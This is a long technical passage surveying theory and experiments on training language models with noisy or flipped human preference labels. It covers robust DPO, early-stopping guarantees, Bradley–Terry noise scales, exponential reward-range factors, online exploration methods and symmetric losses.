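In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on IMDb film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large, a small language model, the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of each review and had it write the rest, aiming for a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs of completions whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, selected 10,000 of them for training, and reversed each label with probability 0.4. The table gives the mean reward at the end of training.

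| Loss | DPO family | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Conservative, ε = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, ε = 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels at every checkpoint. Ordinary DPO's score fell to 0.72 partway through training, then recovered. The standard deviation of its individual scores was 0.32, as it would be if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest 0, so it was probably writing a negative review about one time in eight. The conservative loss did worse than the ordinary loss in direct training but better when used to train a separate reward model.

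This test suits the correction because the researchers injected the flips themselves, so they knew the rate, and the higher-scoring review was always the preferred one in the clean labels. They also used β = 0.1 for every method in the DPO family. Flips shrink the reward differences that ordinary DPO fits, and for closely matched pairs, multiplying β by 1 − 2ε would roughly cancel that effect. Some of robust DPO's advantage might therefore disappear if each method had its own β.

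The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which records people's choices between chatbot replies. The researchers flipped no labels themselves. They tried ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the corrected loss, and accuracy on part of the test set was highest at 0.1. They then used another language model to compare the trained models' replies with the ones annotators had chosen.

| Method | Improvement in win rate over the starting model, GPT-2 Large | Same, Llama-2-7B |
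|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The ranking is the same for both models. But nobody knows the flip rate in this dataset, and ordinary DPO had no corresponding setting to tune, so the result is weaker evidence for the noise model than the IMDb test.

Robust DPO did less well in later comparisons by developers of rival methods. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped, and gave robust DPO and cDPO the true flip rate. It measured win rates against a policy trained by DPO on clean labels, so 50% would be parity. Robust DPO averaged 45.3%, ordinary DPO 40.7% and cDPO 36.8%. The correction therefore recovered about half of the loss, whereas on IMDb it had recovered all of it. *CompassDPO*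 (2026) used safety data and the same range of flip rates, and found that robust DPO and cDPO declined more slowly than ordinary DPO but still deteriorated noticeably at the higher rates. Across experiments, the exact correction improves on ordinary DPO fairly consistently, while cDPO helps in some and harms in others.

### Ordinary DPO after a few steps

Robust DPO's theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, but developers rarely reach it because they stop training early to avoid overfitting. Im and Li instead analyse early training, and their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three methods train the policy to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, but IPO uses a squared error and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin is large enough.

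Im and Li use simplified data in which every prompt has the same two possible answers, such as yes and no. The model turns each prompt into a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts whose right answer is "yes" form one cluster, and those whose right answer is "no" form another. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, whose concentration γ determines how tightly the points gather around the centre. A typical point lies about 52 degrees from the centre of its cluster at γ = 2, and about 86 degrees away at γ = 1/8. The angle between the two centres is 2φ. Each prompt has a definite right answer, but its label is flipped with probability ε.

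At the start of training, every label has equal influence under all three losses. The first step therefore moves the model along the difference between the average positions of the prompts labeled "yes" and "no". Random flips shrink this difference by the factor 1 − 2ε but leave its direction unchanged on average. Chance variation among n prompts tilts the direction by order √(log n/n). As long as the remaining difference is large compared with the tilt, the model separates the clusters correctly. Limiting training time keeps the boundary close to this first direction.

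The theorem measures risk, the probability that the trained model favours the wrong answer on a new prompt. It states that, if the centres are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n/n),

then with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²) the risk is at most

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant and C depends on φ, γ and the training time. The second formula contains neither ε nor n, so the bound on the risk stays the same until the flip rate reaches the limit. It falls exponentially with d, but only when the clusters are reasonably tight. At d = 512, the exponential is about e^(−34) for γ = 1 and about 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing.

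Setting C to 1 shows how the tolerated flip rate changes with the amount of data:

| Labels n | Tolerated ε at γ = 2 | Tolerated ε at γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.084 |
| 10,000 | 0.439 | 0.348 |
| 1 million | 0.493 | 0.481 |
| 100 million | 0.4991 | 0.4979 |

The limit approaches one half as n grows because log n/n tends to zero, but it stays below one half for every finite n because log n/n is positive. Solving for n shows that the amount of data required grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor. Near one half, ordinary training therefore has the same growth in data requirements as robust DPO.

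Im and Li prove that when the flip rate ε is 1/2, the expected risk is exactly 1/2 for any n, γ and φ. Reversing every label in a training dataset produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so if the original model has risk R, the new one has risk 1 − R. At ε = 1/2, the two datasets are equally likely, so the expected risk is 1/2. By the same symmetry, the expected risks at ε and 1 − ε sum to 1, which makes the curve of expected risk nearly straight close to ε = 1/2.

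The formal version of the theorem has two conditions that are hard to meet together. The first requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, so the centres must be at least 157 degrees apart. The second requires tan φ to be at most √(log n). When cos φ is below 1/5, tan φ exceeds √24, so both conditions can hold only if log n is above 24, which means more than 26 billion labels. The limit on tan φ excludes clusters on exactly opposite sides of the sphere, which should be the easiest to separate, so it probably comes from the method of proof, and a better proof might remove it. Even without that limit, C is above 400, and the theorem would allow no flips with fewer than about 10 million labels. The experiments by Im and Li therefore test whether the predicted pattern also appears well outside the theorem's range.

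### Simulations and tests on Llama models

In their simulations, Im and Li drew points from the two clusters at d = 512 and trained a linear model with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They varied the concentration from 1/8 to 2, the number of samples from 200 to 2,000, and the flip rate ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, repeating each setting 100 times. With tight clusters, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of flip rates, then fell towards 50% as ε approached 0.5. With loose clusters or few samples, it began to fall at much lower flip rates. Near ε = 0.5 the decline was roughly linear, as expected from the symmetry argument.

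For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's collection of behavioural evaluations. They chose this collection because its labels are cleaner than those of the helpful-harmless data, which let them control the noise from zero upwards. The model's average representations of positive and negative prompts were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between parties who cannot communicate), but only 5.1 units apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". For both behaviours, they varied the noise rate ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, with ten runs for each setting.

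With all three losses, accuracy began its linear decline at a higher flip rate on the well-separated behaviour than on the poorly separated one. Separation also depended on the model, with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B showing the largest separation on both behaviours and resisting noise best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest separation and did worst. A developer could therefore estimate a dataset's sensitivity to flips by measuring the separation before training, although two behaviours are a small basis for a general rule.

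Im and Li also checked whether real representations resemble the clusters they assume. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations have nearly equal length, about 140 units, and an average cosine of 0.96 with the centre of their own group, which fits a tight cluster on a sphere. The group centres are 18.3 units apart. If that distance is on the same scale as the lengths, the centres are separated by only about 8 degrees, compared with the 157 degrees that the formal theorem requires.

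The same paper also covers labels that become random as the noise scale ω grows, which Im and Li call ω-uncertain labels. They convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and prove nearly the same theorem, except that the tolerated rate is lower by an additional amount of order 1/d. More labels do not reduce this amount, so for a fixed model the proven limit stays slightly below one half even as n grows without bound.

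To test this on Llama, they trained a linear classifier to stand in for the true reward and searched for the ω that produced each average error rate. An error rate of 0.4 required an ω of 14.25 for the poorly separated behaviour and 73 for the well-separated one, while 0.45 required 29 and 148. Halving the gap between the error rate and 0.5 thus roughly doubled ω, and reaching 0.5 required an infinite ω. The accuracy curves resembled those for random flips.

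### Recovering a policy and ordering pairs

The two theorems promise different things.

| | Chowdhury and colleagues | Im and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | corrected for flips | ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC |
| Learner must know ε | yes | no |
| Clean labels | Bradley–Terry | one right answer per prompt |
| Training | exact minimum of the loss | limited number of steps |
| Promise | reward close to that of the optimal penalized policy | correct order on most new pairs |
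| Data needed near ε = 1/2 | grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)² | grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithm |

Ordering a pair requires only the sign of the reward difference. Flipping labels at a rate ε below one half preserves that sign, and a theorem in *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implies that ordinary DPO recovers it from unlimited data. Im and Li's result therefore needs no correction and no knowledge of ε.

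A policy also depends on the size of the difference. In the running example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often. The optimal policy then gives A 80% of the time. After training on unlimited labels with ε = 0.3, ordinary DPO would give A 62% of the time, cDPO about 55%, and robust DPO 80%. All three order the pair correctly, so their risk in Im and Li's sense is zero. But the ordinary DPO policy earns 0.25 less reward on average than the optimal one (0.18 × 1.39), and more data would not reduce this shortfall.

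Neither theorem directly predicts how good a language model's answers will be. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this for ordinary DPO. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on summarization and dialogue, using a larger model as the true reward. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong by flipping labels at random, raising the noise scale, or adding random errors to the rewards. They then counted how often the trained model's answers scored higher than the starting model's.

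Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. All three kinds of noise had similar effects at the same error rate. The slow decline followed by a steep one resembles Im and Li's curves, although the tasks and the measure are quite different. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help and sometimes made results worse, which is plausible if flips already make ordinary DPO move the model too little.

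The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but it won less than half with completely random labels, so random labels harmed the model in this experiment. This does not contradict Im and Li's risk of exactly one half, because their result concerns the order of two given answers, while Gao and colleagues measured answers that the model wrote itself. Training on random labels can make those answers worse by moving the model away from a good starting point.

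## Noise that grows as two answers become closer in value

Random flips at a fixed rate make every comparison equally likely to be mislabeled, including those between a good answer and a terrible one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose almost at random only when the difference in reward between two answers is small relative to the noise scale ω. Their error rate can then get arbitrarily close to one half, but errors are most common where choosing the worse answer loses the least reward.

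### Bounded noise and Tsybakov's condition

*Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) defines bounded (Massart) noise as noise in which an adversary may flip each label independently with probability at most η, a fixed number below one half. Uniform random flips are the special case in which every probability equals η. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) equivalently describes the adversary as controlling only a randomly selected share η of the labels. A halfspace is a rule that classifies an example by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Predicting which of two answers has the higher reward is the same problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the difference between the answers' features as the example.

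For Bradley–Terry labels, η depends on the smallest reward difference. With ω = 1 and a minimum difference of 0.1, annotators pick the worse answer at most 47.5% of the time. With a minimum of 0.001, the limit rises to 49.975%, and without a minimum, the noise is unbounded.

The definition of Massart noise varies. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) allows η to equal one half, and notes that the original definition did too. Bradley–Terry labels always satisfy that version, so a claim that a method tolerates Massart noise means little unless the reader knows which version the theorem uses.

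Tsybakov's condition limits how many comparisons can be nearly random, instead of limiting the error on each one. It lets flip probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half for a fraction of the examples, as *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) explains. In symbols, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of comparisons with error probability of at least 1/2 − t ≤ A · t^k,

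where A and k are positive constants. A smaller k allows more near-ties and makes learning harder.

Bradley–Terry labels usually satisfy this condition with k = 1. When Δ/ω is small, the error probability is about 1/2 − |Δ|/(4ω), so it is within t of one half when |Δ| is below about 4ωt. If reward differences are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and ω = 1, the error probability exceeds 49% on 2% of pairs and 49.9% on 0.2%. Raising ω to 10 increases these shares to 20% and 2%, and at ω = 100 the error probability exceeds 49% on every pair. The constant A grows in proportion to ω, so a theorem that fixes A also limits the noise scale.

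### Why errors on close pairs cost little

Suppose annotators compare one pair n times and the learner picks the answer with more votes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority to exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). For a small difference, p − 1/2 is about Δ/(4ω), which turns the limit into exp(−nΔ²/(8ω²)). A wrong choice costs Δ, so the expected loss is at most about

Δ · exp(−nΔ²/(8ω²)).

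As Δ increases, the first factor grows and the exponential shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = 2ω/√n, where the product reaches its maximum of 2e^(−1/2) · ω/√n, or about 1.2ω/√n. This bounds the loss without assuming a minimum difference in value between the two answers.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. A normal approximation puts the true maximum at about 0.34ω/√n, which occurs at a difference of about 1.5ω/√n. When the votes are the only evidence of which answer is better, majority voting is the best possible rule, so no method can improve on that worst case. The table uses the same approximation for n = 10,000 and ω = 1.

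| Δ | Annotators' error rate | Probability of a wrong majority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.98% | 48% | 0.0005 |
| 0.015 | 49.6% | 23% | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 48.8% | 0.6% | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | under 0.0001% | under 0.000001 |

Requiring the correct order for every pair would take far more labels. When two answers differ in value by 0.0004, annotators err 49.99% of the time. By the Hoeffding calculation for flipped labels, ordering that pair correctly with 95% confidence takes about 150 million labels, while getting it wrong would lose only 0.0004 in value.

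High error rates are harmless here only because they occur on pairs whose answers differ little in value. If annotators erred 49.9% of the time on every pair, whatever its Δ, a majority vote over 10,000 labels would still pick the worse answer 42% of the time. For a pair with Δ = 1, the expected loss would be 0.42.

Tsybakov's condition improves the average bound. If the differences in value are spread evenly between 0 and 2, averaging the bound over them gives about 2ω²/n, which is 0.0002 in the setting of the table. This average falls as 1/n, whereas the worst case falls as 1/√n. Without the condition, the guarantee still holds, but at the slower rate. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues has the same slower rate and also does not assume a minimum difference between answers.

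### How the noise scale affects estimates of size

The worst-case loss depends on ω/√n, so enough data overcomes any fixed noise scale, but more data doesn't help if ω grows as fast as √n. With Δ = 1 and 10,000 labels, the majority is almost never wrong at ω = 10, but it is wrong 31% of the time at ω = 100 and 48% at ω = 1,000. No single sample size works for every ω, and the same is true for Im and Li's ω-uncertain labels.

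Estimating how much better an answer is, as opposed to which is better, becomes harder at both extremes of ω. If a share s of the labels favours A and the learner knows ω, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference is ω · ln(s/(1 − s)). The share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the logarithm changes at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)) as the share changes. Multiplying these gives the standard error,

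ω/√(n · p(1 − p)).

The table shows the results for a true difference of 1 and 10,000 labels. An upset is a label for the worse answer.

| ω | Share choosing the better answer | Expected upsets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.45 | often no finite estimate |
| 0.15 | 99.87% | 13 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 67 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 92.4% | 759 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2,689 | 0.023 |
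| 10 | 52.5% | 4,750 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 4,975 | 2.0 |

For large ω the standard error is about 2ω/√n, and at ω = 100 it is twice the true difference. The estimate is most precise near ω = 0.42, where annotators pick the better answer 92% of the time. At smaller ω the error rises again because annotators rarely pick the worse answer, and the size of the difference can be estimated only from how often they do.

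At ω = 0.1, about 64% of datasets contain no upset. The estimate for these datasets is infinite, because a larger fitted difference always makes a unanimous dataset more likely. One upset would give an estimate of 0.92, and two would give 0.85. A developer can keep the estimate finite by capping or penalizing large rewards, but in a unanimous dataset the cap or penalty determines the estimate. A single label almost always gives the correct order, but a policy trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty also depends on the size of the difference, as does any choice that gives up some reward on one prompt to gain more on another.

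### The factor exponential in the reward range

The same loss of information about size produces the factor 1/γ in the bound by Zhu and colleagues. As in the proof for robust DPO, the error in the fitted weights comes from dividing the gradient's random variation by the loss's curvature. A comparison contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the logistic function. The proof replaces this slope, for every comparison, with the smallest value it can take in the allowed range. If R is the largest allowed reward, their theorem for pairs has

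1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

However, their theorem for rankings split into pairs uses e^(2R), because two answers with rewards of R and −R differ by 2R. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) finds the same growth in problems where a learner repeatedly chooses two options to compare. With rewards of up to 5, the factor exceeds 22,000.

Only the ratio of rewards to ω matters, so a small noise scale has the same effect as a large reward range. For example, rewards between −1 and 1 with ω = 0.1 are equivalent to rewards between −10 and 10 with ω = 1, where e^(2R) is about 485 million.

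The standard error for a single pair grows more slowly than the worst-case factor. It contains the square root of 1/(p(1 − p)), because near-certain choices also vary little from one sample to the next. For a difference of 10 and ω = 1, the square root is about 148, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case factor. The proof combines the largest variation with the smallest curvature, although the two never occur in the same comparison. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) identifies this use of worst-case curvature as a common source of exponential factors, and notes that some work on bandits with yes-or-no feedback has reduced them by keeping the local slopes.

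Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which does not include γ. They call their procedure optimal up to a constant factor, which is accurate if the reward range is fixed. But the lower bound does not establish whether the exponential factor is necessary.

### Choosing comparisons to avoid the factor

A learner can avoid the factor by comparing answers of similar quality. Suppose two answers differ by 10 and ω = 1. Comparing them directly with n labels gives an estimate of the gap with variance 22,000/n. If nine intermediate answers divide the gap into ten steps of 1, and the learner spends n/10 labels on each step, the total variance is about 509/n. The chain reaches the same precision with about 1/43 as many labels.

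*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds an algorithm on this idea for online RLHF, in which the model writes new answers and annotators label them during training. Earlier online methods had guarantees that grew exponentially with R_max, the width of the reward range, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

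The problem arises when a method compares new answers with those of a weak fixed model. Suppose the weak model's answer has reward 0 and two candidates have rewards of 8 and 9. The candidates beat the weak answer 99.97% and 99.99% of the time. Identifying the better candidate from these comparisons with 95% confidence takes about 55,000 labels, but only 11 are needed if annotators compare the candidates with each other.

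The algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the comparison model:

1. It starts with the original model as the comparison model.
2. It trains a policy on comparisons against that model, using the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that would be likely to beat it.
3. The trained policy becomes the new comparison model, and training starts again.

Even against a weak opponent, the trained policy ends up better by at least a constant amount. After about R_max rounds, the comparison model is close enough to the best policy for preferences to be informative. The proof uses a lemma for answers whose reward exceeds the comparison answer's by at most 1. For these, the shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times the shortfall in the probability of winning.

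The resulting theorem guarantees a suboptimality gap of g with a number of samples that grows as d · R_max⁷/g², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the reward range, but at R_max = 10 the seventh power is already 10 million, while e^10 is about 22,000. If an exponential factor multiplies the error, however, its square enters the sample size, and the square of e^10 is about 485 million. Whether the new bound is better at moderate ranges therefore depends on the exponent and constants of the older one. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes.

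Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model in place of annotators. They dropped one term of the bonus because sampling the answers for it was too slow. After three rounds, the win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. The gains are modest and combine the effects of the bonus and the comparison model.

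In a separate test using online DPO, Chen and colleagues varied only the opponent. In one condition, both answers came from the current policy. In the other, one answer came from the current policy and one from the original model. After three rounds, the policies beat the original model 91% and 89% of the time, respectively. But between the second and third rounds, the distribution of rewards hardly changed in the condition that used the original model, as one would expect if the policy no longer learned anything from easy wins.

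### Noiseless choices between random outcomes

Even with no noise and unlimited data, preferences may not single out a best policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* for preferences over trajectories, which are complete runs of an agent's states and actions. Their proof uses three policies, here called X, Y and Z. X earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise. Y always earns 0.02. Z earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.208, 0.02 and 0.30, so Z is best.

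An annotator who sees one run from each of two policies and always picks the run with the higher reward produces a cycle. The last column of the table gives the corresponding probabilities for Bradley–Terry choices with ω = 1.

| Comparison | No noise | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y beats X | 80% | 46% |
| Z beats Y | 60% | 57% |
| X beats Z | 52% | 48% |

Without noise, every policy loses to one of the others. Noiseless choices depend only on the order of the five possible rewards. Changing the 0.5 reward to 0.3 would leave the order and all the labels the same, but Z's expected reward would fall to 0.18 and X would be best. With ω = 1, annotators' choices also depend on the size of each reward difference, and the policy with the higher expected reward wins every comparison. Noise removes the cycle in this example, but at ω = 0.001 choices are nearly noiseless and the cycle returns.

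Xu and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. Whenever one policy has a higher expected reward than another, they require a random run of the better policy to win with probability at least

1/2 + C₀ · (difference in expected reward),

where C₀ is a positive constant. This allows near-random choices between policies of nearly equal value, so the noise need not be bounded. They show that the assumption holds if the preference for one run over another is proportional to the difference in reward. It also holds if the environment is deterministic and the better run always wins with the same probability above one half, because each policy then produces a single run. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) later showed that a complete and transitive ranking of random outcomes is still not enough for an optimal policy to exist. A sufficient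 condition is that the ranking is also consistent, which means roughly that mixing two options with the same third one does not reverse the preference between them.

Under this assumption, the algorithms by Xu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and use comparisons to find the best action in each state. With a suitable method for choosing comparisons, and a further condition on preferences among three policies, they reach a gap of g with about H²SA/g² comparisons, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Their lower bound is smaller by a factor of about H². Noise affects the number of comparisons through C₀, which Xu and colleagues treat as a constant. Their proofs require an accuracy proportional to C₀ in each state, so the number of comparisons grows as 1/C₀². For Bradley–Terry labels with large ω, C₀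 is about 1/(4ω), so the number of comparisons again grows as ω².

Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on Bradley–Terry labels generated with ω = 0.001, which makes them nearly noiseless, and with ω = 1. On a four-by-four grid where the agent moves right or down, the algorithm almost always found the exact best policy at ω = 0.001. At ω = 1, its results and those of two older methods varied widely. Nearly noiseless labels are harmless on this grid if each action always has the same result, because the ranking of the runs then determines the best policy.

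### A scaling law that holds at each fixed noise scale

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much reward n noisy comparisons can add to a policy. In their model, the rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each prompt admits a random share a of these answers. The policy may move at most K, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a base policy that ignores rewards. Its expected gain is then at most

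τ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2an)}).

A policy at distance K from one that ignores rewards can gain at most τ√(2K). Because n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, the policy also can't do better on average than the best admissible answer among them. The proof combines these two limits, and neither depends on how reliable the labels are, so the bound is the same with and without noise. With a = 1 and K large enough not to affect it, the bound is 4.7τ for 30,000 comparisons and 5.2τ for 300,000.

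Their lower bound is a gain that a suitable dataset and reward model can achieve:

c(ω/τ) · τ · √(min{K, ln(a√(2n))}).

The constant c depends only on the ratio of the noise scale to the spread of rewards. For any fixed ratio, noise does not change the form of the scaling law. As ω grows without limit, the labels become useless and c must fall to zero, but the upper bound does not reflect this.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. In the noisy version they drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. For each small model, they then picked its highest-scoring answer among up to 8,192 candidates, using the number of candidates that gave the highest true reward. For the smallest model, √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak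 reward without noise and 95.1% with it. With noise, log n explained slightly more, 95.4%, so the noisy results do not favour the predicted form over its closest alternative. The noisy runs used only one noise scale, so they did not test how c depends on ω.

The proof of the lower bound has an explicit error term that is large at both extremes of ω. It compares every pair among m = √(2n) answers once and ranks the answers by their share of wins. The reward lost through a wrong ranking is at most about

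8ω · exp((4τ/ω)√(ln m)) · √(2 ln m/m),

plus a smaller term. This falls below one standard deviation of the rewards at about 10^13 comparisons for ω = 10τ, 5 × 10^14 for ω = 100τ and 10^70 for ω = τ. For smaller datasets, the proof falls back on a cruder rule that samples two answers and picks the one annotators preferred.

The exponential comes from the same step as in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, which uses the smallest slope of the logistic function over the whole range of rewards. The task here is only to pick the best answer, which requires knowing the order of the rewards but not their size. As ω shrinks to zero, the labels approach noiseless labels, for which Aouad and colleagues prove a gain with a constant that does not depend on ω. The guarantee therefore deteriorates at small ω because of a weakness in the proof, but at large ω because the labels carry less information.

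## Learning when the amount and form of noise are unknown

Robust DPO needs the flip rate ε, and the Bradley–Terry theorems need the noise scale ω. Developers usually know neither, so they must estimate the noise from the same labels they want to learn from, which sometimes include several per pair.

### What disagreement between annotators measures

Suppose every pair has a definite right answer and two annotators err independently at rate ε. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). If they disagree on 37% of pairs, ε is about 0.245.

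Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but every pair is a fairly close call on which annotators choose A with probability p = 0.755. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is again 37%. A mixture of the two, with a flip rate of 0.1 and p = 0.82, gives the same figure. The disagreement rate alone therefore cannot separate mistakes from close calls. This matters for training because a learner should correct for flips if the disagreement comes from mistakes, whereas the ordinary loss is already right if it comes from close calls.

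Real pairs also differ in difficulty. Annotators would disagree 37% of the time if they were unanimous on 26% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 74%. The less popular answer would then get 37% of the labels on average, instead of the 24.5% it would get if all pairs were equally difficult. These two values are the extremes for independent annotators. For the contractors at OpenAI, who disagreed 27.4% of the time, the range is 16% to 27%. A third annotator does not narrow the range. At 37% disagreement, for example, three annotators would be unanimous on 44.5% of pairs in both cases. Four would be unanimous on 33% of pairs if all were equally difficult and on 35% in the coin-toss case.

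Even unlimited labels for each pair would reveal only the share of annotators who chose each answer, which depends on both ε and p. If the flip rate is uniform, easy pairs can limit it. For example, if 500 annotators all choose the same answer, the rate is almost certainly below 1%. If the rate varies between pairs, agreement on one pair does not limit the rate on others. Annotators who share a misconception also agree with each other, so their errors can make a dataset look cleaner.

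### Estimates for public datasets

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, a software library that compares labels with a classifier's predictions and flags the labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
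| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. The 38.97% of labels that were flagged are only suspicious, and the figure does not estimate how often pairs are flipped. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the HH-RLHF training set, so each chosen and each rejected answer apparently counts as a separate sample.

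A classifier that is given one answer at a time would contradict many labels even if all of them were correct. Suppose the two answers in each pair are independent draws of varying quality and annotators always choose the better one. An answer that is better than 60% of the others is chosen in 60% of its comparisons, so the best prediction for it is "chosen", which is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all answers, the best possible classifier contradicts 25% of the labels. The three datasets with low figures have numerical scores for single answers, which largely avoids this problem.

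Other published figures are just as hard to interpret. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 20% to 40% for pairs that may be "corrupted or inconsistent", a description that covers both mistakes and close calls.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A learner does not need to know the flip rate if flips do not change which reward function has the lowest loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses with this property in a method called SymPO.

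Let m be the fitted reward difference in favour of the recorded choice. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant c for every m. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), for which c is 1. With flips at rate ε, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εc.

If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant and each label flips with the same probability ε below one half, the flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant, so they don't change which of two reward functions has the lower expected loss. The logistic loss in DPO doesn't meet this condition. Its sum ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is 1.4 at m = 0 and 4.0 at m = 4, so a flipped label adds an especially large loss on a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin.

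Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to flips that depend on the label, assuming both flip rates are below one half. The extension works if the two answers appear in random order, which makes the flips uniform. Their example of such noise is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. But this annotator has flip rates of 0 and 1, so the theorem's assumption excludes the example.

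With unlimited data that cover every pair, minimizing a symmetric loss puts the answers in the correct order. That is enough to raise the expected true reward above the starting model's, because the optimal penalized policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that rises with its fitted reward, so better answers get larger factors. The theorem does not bound the size of the improvement, and it has no finite-sample version.

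Symmetric losses discard the size of a preference. If more than half of the labels favour A, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the fitted difference grows. A flexible policy would end up always giving answer A, whether 99% or 51% of labels favoured it. In DPO, the fitted difference settles at a finite value, so β limits how far the policy moves. With a sigmoid loss, the developer has to limit this by stopping training early.

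In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward, the researchers trained on 10,000 pairs. At ε = 0.4, the sigmoid loss ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly and the logistic loss 58.3%. Without flips, the figures were 91.2% and 89.8%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers against reference answers, which gave these win rates:

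| Method | UltraFeedback, ε = 0 | UltraFeedback, ε = 0.4 | HH-RLHF, ε = 0 | HH-RLHF, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 55.5% | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Robust DPO, true ε | 60.4% | 55.2% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 60.7% | 85.8% | 82.1% |

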